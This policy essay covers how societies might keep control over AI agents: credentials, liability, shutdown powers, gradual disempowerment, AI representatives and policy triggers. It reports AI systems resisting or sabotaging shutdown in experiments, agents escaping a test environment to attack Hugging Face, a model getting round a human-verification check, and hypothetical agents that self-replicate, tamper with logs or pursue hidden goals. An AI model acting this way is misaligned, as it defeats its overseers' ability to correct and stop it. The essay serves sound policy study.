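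They distinguish three settings. An organisation that uses only its own agents can identify them all and switch them off. Several organisations can agree on common rules for a shared marketplace, though none can control the others' agents. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to enforce a shutdown across platforms. A commercial platform can give credentials to its own agents, but it has no reason to do so for an agent running on a stranger's computer.

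The technical standards for such credentials already exist, but there is no issuer that everyone trusts, comparable to Let's Encrypt, the free service that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this works badly for agents that run for months.

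An agent's credential is of little use unless it can be traced to a person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88. One owner could use many agents to praise a bad product or to make a single company's demands look like those of a crowd. Tracing every agent to its owner would make this harder, but it would also create a record of what people do. Jenkins and colleagues note that investigating a medical agent's mistakes requires logs that may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest giving courts, regulators and users access to different parts of the record.

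Governments can't inspect every private computer, but they could require banks, cloud companies and large websites to refuse agents without credentials. These agents would still exist, though they would find it harder to get money or computing power. Some would pose as people. Reid and colleagues warn that capable agents increasingly defeat the tests websites use to tell agents from people, and Claude Mythos 5 got round a similar check during its attack.

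Some agents may have no accountable owner. Somebody may set one up to act on its own behalf, or an agent may keep running after its owner is gone. For example, a trading company might go bankrupt after paying for a year of computing, and its agent might continue to trade after the staff leave. In a more serious case, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. The organisation that first used it may still be blamed, but it no longer controls the copies. A company can reduce the risk by capping an agent's spending and the number of copies, but Reid and colleagues find nobody who could shut down copies spread across the open internet.

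They leave lawyers to decide whether such agents should become legal persons. Legal personhood would give victims someone to sue, but the agent would need its own property to pay them, and the people who released it might escape responsibility. It would be safer to hold the last known owner responsible until another person accepts the agent. If no owner can be found, the law could require the company hosting the agent to suspend it after a short notice, much as a council tows away an abandoned car.

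### Liability, insurance and property

Liability gives firms a reason to limit their agents without requiring regulators to foresee every mistake. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, software, including AI, can count as a product for no-fault liability, so someone harmed by a defective agent does not have to prove that its maker was careless.

The victim still has to find the right defendant. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a single task may involve one company's model, another's software for running it, several plug-ins and the user's own data, and the logs that would explain a mistake may belong to yet another party. According to Perez, under the EU AI Act a company that relabels or substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over its provider's legal duties, even if the original developer continues to run the model. Responsibility can therefore move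 to a company with less power to stop the system. Within a company, the blame may fall on a junior employee who had to approve the agent's work but had no realistic chance to check it.

A firm can also put its agents in a subsidiary with no assets, which leaves victims with nothing to collect. Compulsory insurance would give them a source of compensation, as it does for car accidents. Insurers would have a reason to inspect agents and charge more for risky ones.

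Correlated failures make this insurance difficult to provide, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms whose agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, suppose each failure leads to a $1 million claim. If the failures are independent, an insurer that charges $12 million a month and pays out about $10 million does well. If all the agents share one fault, claims still average $10 million a month, but they arrive all at once and total $1 billion. After three years the insurer would have collected $432 million, and there would be a 30 percent chance that the $1 billion in claims had already arrived. Private insurers would probably exclude shared faults or limit how many customers could use the same model. Such a limit would be useful in itself because it would reward diversity among models.

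Neither liability nor insurance helps much with losses that no individual can take to court, such as a population's declining influence over its government.

Limits on an agent's assets are meant to restrict its ability to act without its owner. An agent with its own money could rent computing power, hire people and keep running after the company that created it is gone. Reid and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which more capable agents strike better bargains, spend the proceeds on computing power and become more capable still. The evidence covers only the bargaining step, and the rest of the loop is extrapolation.

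The law could forbid agents to hold property in their own name and cap what each one may spend in total. A cap suited to the task would be little burden to firms, since an agent that books business trips doesn't need access to the payroll. Banks could enforce the cap on ordinary accounts, but they could do much less about cryptocurrency, or about a company whose human director signs whatever an agent drafts.

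### Who may order an agent stopped

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that the present arrangements for stopping AI systems are improvised. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack before anyone knew whose agents they were. Perez observes that the government relied on export controls and Hugging Face on its own security because no American law specifies who may stop a running AI system.

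Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies from several countries. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to a system in operation:

- The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and users must suspend a system if they have reason to think it dangerous. Officials can order a product off the market, but no public authority may press the button.
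- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Because so many officials have this power, none is clearly responsible for using it.
- Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident, and lets the state order a suspension.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that the US Congress has not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. The company could ask for the order to be reconsidered, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

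An agent that can understand how it could be shut down poses a special problem, Perez argues, because the law has always assumed that only people scheme. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, but prosecutors could charge the people who had programmed them to do so. An agent might work out how its owners would stop it and prevent them, without anyone having intended this. It might also tamper with the logs and test results on which an official would base a shutdown order. The threat of a fine would not deter the agent, though it could still encourage its developer to take more care.

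Experiments show that AI models can resist shutdown, but not that they commonly do. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. In a different benchmark, which used realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16 percent, one of the lowest for any kind of misconduct.

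Agents can also obey too readily. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. A legal power to stop agents therefore needs a way to prove that an order is genuine.

An agent should have no say in whether an order to stop it takes effect. Perez points out that a model can act only through other software, and somebody can revoke that software's passwords whatever the model does. But different companies may run the model, the software and the servers, and stopping one part can leave the rest working. He proposes a law that would require each company to maintain a way to stop its own part and allow one agency to give orders to all of them in an emergency. The agency would have to give reasons, state what would allow the service to resume, and let companies appeal. Its orders would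 expire unless it renewed them. Without these safeguards, a government could use the same power against a company it disliked. In June the government disclosed no specific security finding to justify its directive.

A legal power is no use without the equipment to carry it out. Perez had two AI models classify 1,213 incidents of harm from a public database, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where somebody could in principle have stopped an agentic system, the technical means were usually missing, whereas for harms such as fraud and deepfakes it was usually the legal authority. The 80 percent is probably too high as a measure of how often stops fail, because a system that somebody stops early may do no harm and never enter the database. (Even a successful stop is only safe if people can manage without the agent.)

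### Britain's proposal and the pull of competition

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to reach a deal during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. That is a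 good reason to limit what agents may do while researchers improve those methods.

A principle of human control is easy to endorse because it leaves the hard choices open. A government could sign it and still let a bank's agents approve every loan, as long as a manager could in theory switch them off.

The United States may not accept even the principle. Burnham first presented his plan at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* also reports that the White House is wary of any measure that could cause American companies to lose ground to Asian rivals.

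Competition is a less serious obstacle to limiting agents' authority than to pausing training. A country can regulate how agents are used within its borders, wherever they were developed, without waiting for the United States or China to act. A hospital that requires a doctor's approval won't lose most of its patients to hospitals abroad, but an investment bank or an exporter could lose customers if foreign rivals let agents decide in seconds. Reid and colleagues and Luuk both warn that the demand for speed may weaken human approval. Armed forces will face the strongest pressure to let agents act without it.

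Limits on agents also have drawbacks where there are no foreign rivals. A patient may wait two days for a signature on treatment that an agent could have approved at once, and a compulsory delay can be dangerous in an emergency. Governments can reduce these problems by letting agents grant benefits but requiring a person to decide any refusal, and by exempting urgent actions that can later be reversed. With these exceptions, the limits would not affect most of an agent's ordinary work.

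An international agreement would be most valuable where national law does not apply. A company in France may use an agent whose model runs in Virginia and whose software runs in Singapore, so a French order to stop it would apply to only part of the system. The G20 countries would achieve more by promising to carry out one another's emergency orders and to recognise the same credentials for agents than by declaring that humans must remain in control.

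## How could people keep their influence as AI takes over work and decisions?

Even when rules on what AI agents may do keep people in charge of particular decisions, people can lose influence everywhere else. A country might require a doctor's signature on every refusal of treatment while its wages, tax revenue and public debate come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues, who call this loss gradual disempowerment, sort the possible remedies into four groups: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control, and aligning whole institutions with the people they serve. They do not think the four together would solve the problem. When they first released the argument, they wrote that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

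### Four groups of remedies

One proposal is to measure influence by tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major decisions that AI makes. National accounts record an AI agent's earnings as capital income, the same category as office rent, so statisticians would have to separate them. Decisions are harder to count, because when a manager accepts an AI's recommendation after ten seconds, the AI has arguably made the decision.

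Raymond D (2025), one of the paper's authors, warns in a list of research projects, *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people may game such indicators once policy depends on them. If a law capped the share of loans that AI could approve, a bank could meet the cap by paying clerks to click "approve". Governments may also not want accurate figures, since some of them could gain from having weaker citizens. An independent statistical office would therefore be better suited than a ministry to compile the figures.

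Governments could limit AI's share by requiring human oversight, restricting what agents may own, and taxing AI revenue more heavily. Kulveit and colleagues regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. Raymond D calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term. A rule that only people may refuse loans costs a bank little while its agents are no better than its loan officers, but it costs more as the agents improve. In a slow takeoff, though, a stopgap might last ten years, and during that time people would still have jobs and votes they could use to secure more durable protections.

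The paper proposes strengthening human control through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. Speed matters because a parliament that takes two years to amend a law is a weak check on companies whose agents change their methods every week.

Research on aligning whole institutions has barely begun. Raymond D wants a theory that would explain, for example, why the American constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power, and help people design a state that is neither too strong nor absent. He doubts that more democracy would be enough, because institutions shape what citizens want, and citizens sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. His best guess is that working out the full theory will require aligned AI of nearly human ability. People would then be trusting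 an AI to redesign their government without being sure it was aligned.

### Counting who can decide

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) make the measurement problem easier by looking at who has the power to settle a decision. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members.

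The report proposes three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. It also describes three ways in which AI reduces human agency. People may disappear from decision-making roles, AI systems may gain the power to decide, or AI may control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide.

A five-member board that decides by majority shows how the metrics work. Any three members can win a vote, so each of the ten possible trios is a minimal coalition.

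| AI members on the board | Trios of people only | Mixed trios | Trios of AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority vote. If two members are AIs, they need a human's vote to win, and the three people can still win on their own. If three members are AIs, they can decide without the people, who now need at least one AI's vote. In both cases, nine of the ten possible three-member majorities include both people and AIs, so someone who looked only at typical votes might not notice that anything important had changed.

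The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so the loss shows only in their composition. Size is the better indicator when people leave and nobody replaces them. If two of five human members retire this way, any two of the remaining three can decide, so the minimal coalitions shrink to two members but are still entirely human.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The right number depends on the voting rule. For a five-member board that decides by majority, the natural minimum is three people. If the same board needed four votes to act, two people could block a decision by three AIs but couldn't decide anything without AI support. A law on minimum participation would have to say whether people must be able to act by themselves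 or only to block.

Counting seats also understates the power of AIs that vote alike. Suppose the two AI members run on the same model and always agree, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AIs lose only if all three people oppose them, which happens one time in eight, so they are on the winning side about 88 percent of the time. If all five members voted independently, each would be on the winning side about 69 percent of the time. A participation rule should therefore treat copies of one model as a bloc.

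Few organisations are likely to give an AI system a formal vote soon, so control of the agenda is the more immediate problem. If an AI adviser reduces twenty possible sites for a hospital to three and a human board chooses among them, only people vote, but the AI has already ruled out seventeen sites. Boudreaux points out in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that this kind of influence would be practically invisible, because people would never know about the options AI had excluded.

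He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. Overrides become rarer when the advice improves, but also when people stop reading it. A board could tell which is happening by occasionally drawing up its own shortlist before it sees the adviser's. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything.

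In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one human dictator, so it matters who is in it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain their influence if AI systems were in it: the systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complex. The RAND report therefore recommends that organisations keep enough human expertise to take decisions back, and that they check whether they could do so. The team behind the report is also developing "agency audits" to estimate how a new AI model would affect human decision-making.

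### A representative for every person

Participation rules protect the people who hold the reserved seats, but most people will never sit on a board. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote Plan A, proposes giving everyone an AI representative instead. "The intelligence curse" is a related worry that the powerful will neglect people whose work has lost its value. Greenblatt doubts that this would disempower all of humanity, but thinks it could well concentrate power in a small group.

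A representative would be loyal to one person and able to compete with the AI systems that others use. It could invest its client's savings as shrewdly as a large fund. It would also warn the client if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government, and point out when the client seemed to be making a mistake by the client's own standards. Greenblatt thinks such representatives would solve most of the problem if people got them before losing their power.

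He would also require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models, with much deeper access than customers get by writing instructions. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user, much as rival telephone companies sell services over one network. This would need a separate safeguard against misuse, such as making biological weapons. His other main recommendation is to show the public what AI can do, through openness and frequent releases, so that people bargain while they still have power. He thinks takeoff may be too fast for this to help much, but considers it more promising for anyone who expects a slower one.

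Greenblatt gives lower priority to several popular ideas:

- Tools that make people more productive. The Intelligence Curse, a rival set of proposals, argues that institutional reforms alone won't be stable and that decentralised technology should keep people economically relevant. Greenblatt answers that companies already have huge incentives to build such tools, which may also speed up AI itself and so barely extend the period when human work is valuable.
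- Open models and local AI. He expects these to struggle against the big companies' products, and thinks that forcing the companies to release highly capable models would be very dangerous.
- Redistribution and the defence of democracy. He supports both but expects less benefit from working on them now.
- Research on aligning institutions. He thinks it is hard, and that loyal representatives could do it later.

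The case against productivity tools is weaker if AI spreads slowly, because people and AI will then work side by side for years anyway. Even if tools that need a skilled person don't lengthen that period, they could affect which jobs survive longest.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that AI representatives would help a little, and his own earlier paper recommended something similar. But companies and governments would also have AI, and could pay for much stronger systems. A person who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but both sides rely on human intelligence, so the person has some chance of outwitting the company. A cheap model has much less chance against the best one a company can buy. The company's agents can also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal agents serve clients who want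 different things.

There is some evidence that people with stronger AI agents get better deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods for the company's employees for a week in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 people took part, the stronger models negotiated better prices, and people with weaker agents did not realize they were getting worse deals. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that, in simulated consumer sales, buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 percent more than they would have with strong ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models secured more of the possible gains in supply-chain bargaining and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off.

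A household that spent $30,000 a year through a weaker agent would lose about $600 at that rate, which is too little to count as disempowerment. But experiments with sales probably understate the problem, because someone whose benefits are cut can't switch governments the way a shopper can switch shops. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability would be feasible in a marketplace, but a tax authority has little reason to use a weaker agent. The paper also argues that personal agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users.

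Somebody would also have to supply the representatives. A commenter beneath Greenblatt's post argued that this means training models that are truly loyal to their users and paying to run them for people with no income. A government could require every representative to put the law first, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. Another commenter answered that the powerful are not a single group and some would defend the system against others. That is a fair point about a country with real political competition. In reply to Kulveit, a third commenter proposed that the state give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have the representatives debate under fixed rules, like a parliament the size of the population. This would address the inequality between representatives, but whoever ran the system would be enormously powerful.

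The commenter who had raised the problem of supply also asked the hardest question, which was how a representative could help a labourer who has nothing to bargain with because robots outclass them at every job. The commenter could think of little except marching on data centres. A better representative can get more out of a client's bargaining position but can't create one, so representatives would be most useful early, while employers still need their clients. They could, for example, help a million employees agree to demand shares in the companies that were about to automate their jobs.

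Slow diffusion gives people more time for such deals, but the commenter expected the powerful to benefit most from AI during those years because they have the skill and spare attention to use it well. Unions and political parties have long made up for some of their members' disadvantage by doing the work for them, and they could use representatives too.

### Taxes and dividends

Redistribution also needs revenue that does not shrink with wages. *Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale, which would let a country tax AI that its residents use even if the model runs abroad. American companies that replace workers with machines pay less tax than companies that keep their workers, partly because they avoid payroll taxes. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks correcting this could do more than a new tax on computing, according to the business news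 site PYMNTS. The correction would slow the replacement of workers, whereas a tax on AI use mainly compensates people afterwards, unless it is high enough to discourage use.

Politicians and companies have proposed ways to share the wealth from AI. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a congressional candidate's plan to pay Americans directly if AI displaces workers on a large scale. OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens, with some of its initial money coming from AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders' plan goes much further. According to LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, the largest AI companies would give half their stock, worth an estimated $7 trillion, to a public trust that would also have influence over how the companies are run.

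Plan A relies on a cash dividend. Companies buy permits for computing power and robots, and the American government pays most of the proceeds to all adult citizens. In *Introducing Plan A*, the dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* cites figures of $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035 from the plan's text. Both sets of figures depend on the plan's forecasts of extraordinary growth, and a slow takeoff would produce far smaller payments.

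Linking the dividend to computing power is a good idea even at slower rates of growth. A fixed total payment that began at half of national income would fall to about 6 percent after the economy doubled three times. A payment that grows with the supply of computing power should roughly maintain its share of national income and people's influence as customers, as long as the government keeps paying it.

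Whether the government would keep paying depends on what recipients could do if it stopped. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines and companies that produce the income. The last column below extends that ordering.

| Scheme | What citizens control | If a government no longer wants to share |
|---|---|---|
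| Basic income, including Plan A's dividend | Their votes | It can stop the payments |
| State wealth fund | Their votes, and through the state its rights as a shareholder | It can keep the fund's income for itself |
| Personal shares | Their own dividends and shareholder votes | It has to confiscate private property |
| Personal capital with off switches | The power to halt some of the machines | It faces something like a strike |

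Trammell and Ho include the off switches to show how far the principle could go, and acknowledge the immense risk of building ways to destroy critical infrastructure. The switches would replace the leverage workers have by stopping work. A milder version could stop only new orders at a factory, much as a strike does, without affecting water or electricity.

They also give the best argument that income alone might be enough. Every developed country already supports many people whose labour employers value little, especially old and disabled people, and such support could continue indefinitely. But pensioners vote in large numbers, most of them once worked, and nearly everyone expects to become one. Their children also work and pay taxes. So today's pensions show that a society whose workers have leverage will look after people who don't work, but they are much weaker evidence about a society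 in which hardly anyone works.

Plan A would also pay adults outside the United States and China an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035, when an American would still receive a hundred times as much. The foreign recipients could not vote for the government that paid them, and it would not need their labour, so their income would depend almost entirely on another country's goodwill.

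An income preserves some influence. People with money can choose what to buy, give to campaigns and pay for a lawyer, and a citizen who isn't hungry has more time for politics. But Kulveit and colleagues warned that the payments are only as secure as that influence. Governments could make people more likely to keep their influence by paying part of the dividend in shares that recipients can't sell for some years. People can buy shares with cash, but Trammell and Ho note that many might save too little. They also note that widespread ownership protects even those who own nothing, because it prevents a few people from controlling the economy.

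### When the advisers have goals of their own

It becomes harder for people to keep their influence if AI systems pursue goals of their own. A misaligned AI representative would know its client's finances and worries, might have permission to sign contracts, and could behave well until it no longer needed to. If a hundred million people had representatives built on one model with a hidden goal, those representatives could influence an election more than any political party.

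Greenblatt's rule on outside retraining would help a little by giving people a choice of model versions, but all of them could inherit a fault from the original. Using AI representatives from two unrelated developers would be safer. A client could ask one to criticise the other's advice before any large decision, though both might miss the same problems or share an interest in leaving more decisions to AI.

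The people who most need an AI representative may also be the least able to check it. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability among Claude's users rose faster than signs of dependence or attachment. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4 percent of interactions by November 2025.

Influence also needs to be measured more carefully. Oberman defines a person's disempowerment as the gap between what they could have achieved without an adviser and what they can expect to achieve with one, judged by their original goals. Good advice reduces that gap, so a population that depended completely on excellent advisers could score well until the advice changed. Oberman's stricter test avoids this problem by measuring what people could still secure by their own choices. His model leaves out advisers that change what people want, which a representative could do while still obeying its client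 perfectly.

Some remedies depend less on trusting AI. If three of a board's five members must be human, the two AI members cannot decide alone, whatever their goals. This rule gives little protection against an AI secretary that chooses what the board sees, so in important cases people would have to look for options themselves. Plan A would charge for chip permits, which is a more reliable way to tax AI than a surcharge on use, because inspectors can count the chips in a building, while an agent could falsify usage records.

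Shares give people less control over a company if its AI agents ignore shareholders. Off switches would still work if people held them and no software could disable them. An influence-seeking system would try to talk the owners out of using them, and its warnings about the damage a shutdown would cause might well be accurate. Owners could shut the system down despite those warnings only if enough trained people remained to do the essential work by hand. The RAND report's advice to preserve human expertise is therefore useful whether or not AI has goals of its own.

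Plan A eventually gives up part of this protection on purpose. Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI is fully aligned, the plan would give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. Alexander argues that an aligned system could refuse an order from a leader attempting a coup. By RAND's measure, however, this would create a decisive coalition with no human in it. It would also do so in the field where a mistake about alignment would be hardest to reverse. Requiring both human and AI consent for a launch would also stop such a leader, and it would let people block a launch by the AI.

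## When should policy tighten, if nobody knows which future is coming?

Reserving seats for people, rehearsing shutdowns and checking payments by hand all cost money every year, and they bring little benefit if a country's agents turn out to be easy to control. A government has to decide how cautious to be before it knows which kind of agents it has, but it can compare its options and settle in advance what evidence would change its decision.

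### Three policies and one unknown

Suppose a government can rely on resilience alone, add staged limits on what agents may do, or halt AI development early. Agents will either stay controllable or not. The losses in this table are invented and cover both the harm agents do and the benefits people give up.

| Policy | Loss if agents stay controllable | Loss if they don't | Average loss at a 5% chance that they don't | At 30% | At 70% |
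|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience alone | 5 | 80 | 8.75 | 27.5 | 57.5 |
| Staged limits | 10 | 35 | 11.25 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Early halt | 30 | 20 | 29.5 | 27 | 23 |

If p is the chance that agents become uncontrollable, the average losses are 5 + 75p for resilience, 10 + 25p for staged limits and 30 − 10p for a halt. Staged limits beat resilience once p passes 10 percent, and a halt beats staged limits above about 57 percent. The government therefore doesn't need an exact probability. On these figures, an official who puts the chance at 15 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent should both vote for staged limits.

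Some officials may refuse to give any probabilities. They could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the halt, because its loss never exceeds 30. Or they could minimise their largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the loss they suffer and the smallest loss they could have had. The largest possible regret is 60 for resilience, 25 for a halt and 15 for staged limits, so they would choose staged limits. Because the two rules give different answers, officials would still have to use their judgement to choose between them.

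The 35 in the table matters as much as the probability. It is based on the assumption that limits hold fairly well even against agents that people can't otherwise control. If such agents could get round any limit, the loss would be 80, the same as under resilience, and staged limits would never be worth their extra burden. The government should then rely on resilience if the chance of uncontrollable agents is 29 percent or less, and halt if it is higher. MIRI would probably argue for a number near 80, while Narayanan and Kapoor would probably think 80 is too high even for resilience.

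The example so far assumes that the government chooses only once. In a slow takeoff, it could start with staged limits, watch what happens and halt later if agents prove uncontrollable. Suppose the later halt reduces the loss from 35 to 25. That is still worse than the loss of 20 from an early halt, because agents will have done some damage by then. The case for halting early then depends on whether the government will really be able to halt later.

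| Chance that a later halt is still possible | An early halt is better if the chance of uncontrollable agents exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 0% | 57% |

A government that put the chance of uncontrollable agents at 65 percent should wait if it was sure it could halt later, and halt at once if waiting would make that impossible. A later halt could become impossible if chips spread beyond anyone's control, or if firms came to rely on agents so heavily that nobody dared to stop them. But halting early is also risky, because rivals may keep to an agreement for only a year or two. If the halt ended before the danger arrived, the loss would be far greater than 20.

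The calculation also assumes the government finds out the truth in time. If it can't tell a controllable agent from one that is merely behaving well, it won't know when to use the later halt.

### Building the capacity before deciding to use it

The strongest argument for keeping such options open comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Their case has four premises:

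- AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI would be able to do, or what risks and benefits it would bring.
- A technology with such serious military uses will need some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise. A government can't recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to handle company secrets and draft lawful powers in the month after an emergency.

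Many of Winter and Bullock's measures would place very little burden on companies. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimate it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, and none of those companies objected to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law, as American law already does for railway workers. Other proposals include outside audits, a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and better security against theft, since no government can control the use of a model that foreign spies have already copied.

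Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They think the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth the money. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any scheme with a small chance of helping, and ministers have limited time and political capital whatever their budgets. A more modest version of the argument supports substantial but limited spending. In the example above, if the chance of uncontrollable agents is 30 percent, a guaranteed later halt lowers the average loss under staged limits from 17.5 to 14.5, so the government should spend up to 3 units to keep that halt possible.

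Critics worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede the risk and rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators. For the same reason, they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute in which they believe the US Department of War used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Political control of regulators can also work against expertise. A reader commenting on a shorter version of the argument, by Bullock (2026), noted that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, previously the main American regulator of technology. The reader thought this would make it very hard for the agency to build an expert staff.

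Their proposals leave a gap for agents that spread slowly, because nearly all the information governments would collect concerns the most advanced models and the companies that build them. A regulator could read every safety report from five developers and still not know which hospitals had lost the ability to work without agents. To find out, it would need surveys of how organisations use AI, which also take years to set up.

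In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), the RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues look for a similar starting point that opposing camps and rival countries could share. They argue that people can enjoy the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and if relations between competing powers are stable enough for anyone to build such a society. These conditions depend on each other. A government that expects a rival to attack will hand control of its forces to AI if that makes them faster, even if it has promised to keep humans in control.

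*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) claims that both Washington and Beijing want to keep the power to decide their own future, a point Yuan highlights in a summary for Chinese readers. They share this goal, though each may see the other as the most likely threat to it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a strategy called "AGI Rideout", in which the United States would stop trying to win a race, make its AI industry more resilient, and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If a country can survive coming second, it has less reason to drop its safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought members of Congress together with experts to discuss "no-regrets" actions against AI risk. Building government capacity fits that description fairly well, but it only provides the means to act, and someone still has to decide when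 to use it.

### What a good trigger looks like

Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition, or trigger, occurs. A good trigger is observable, hard to game and early enough to leave time for a response. These qualities conflict. Anyone can count the deaths after an agent shuts down a power grid, but by then it is too late to prevent them. A developer's private forecast may come years earlier, but outsiders can't check it.

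| Possible trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | How somebody could game it | Is it early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model costs more than a set amount to train | Mostly | Train an equally capable model more cheaply | Yes for new models, but it misses the spread of old ones |
| AI doubles the speed of AI research | Only with a company's internal data | Choose flattering benchmarks, or argue about what counts as progress | Yes, if expected speed-ups count |
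| An agent causes serious harm | Usually | Hide the incident or blame a person | Often not |
| Essential services fail a drill in which staff switch off the agents | Yes | Find out the date and bring in extra staff | Yes, if drills begin before people depend on the agents |

California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a trigger can go out of date. The bill, which legislators passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. Winter and Bullock would therefore let a regulator update such definitions without a new law. That would help keep the definitions current, but companies could press the regulator to raise the threshold each time they approach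 it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a trigger that doesn't depend on cost. The company meets this threshold for AI-accelerated progress if AI doubles the pace at which capabilities improve, whether the speed-up is observed or expected. Readers found the original wording unclear, so Anthropic published a clearer definition in April 2026.

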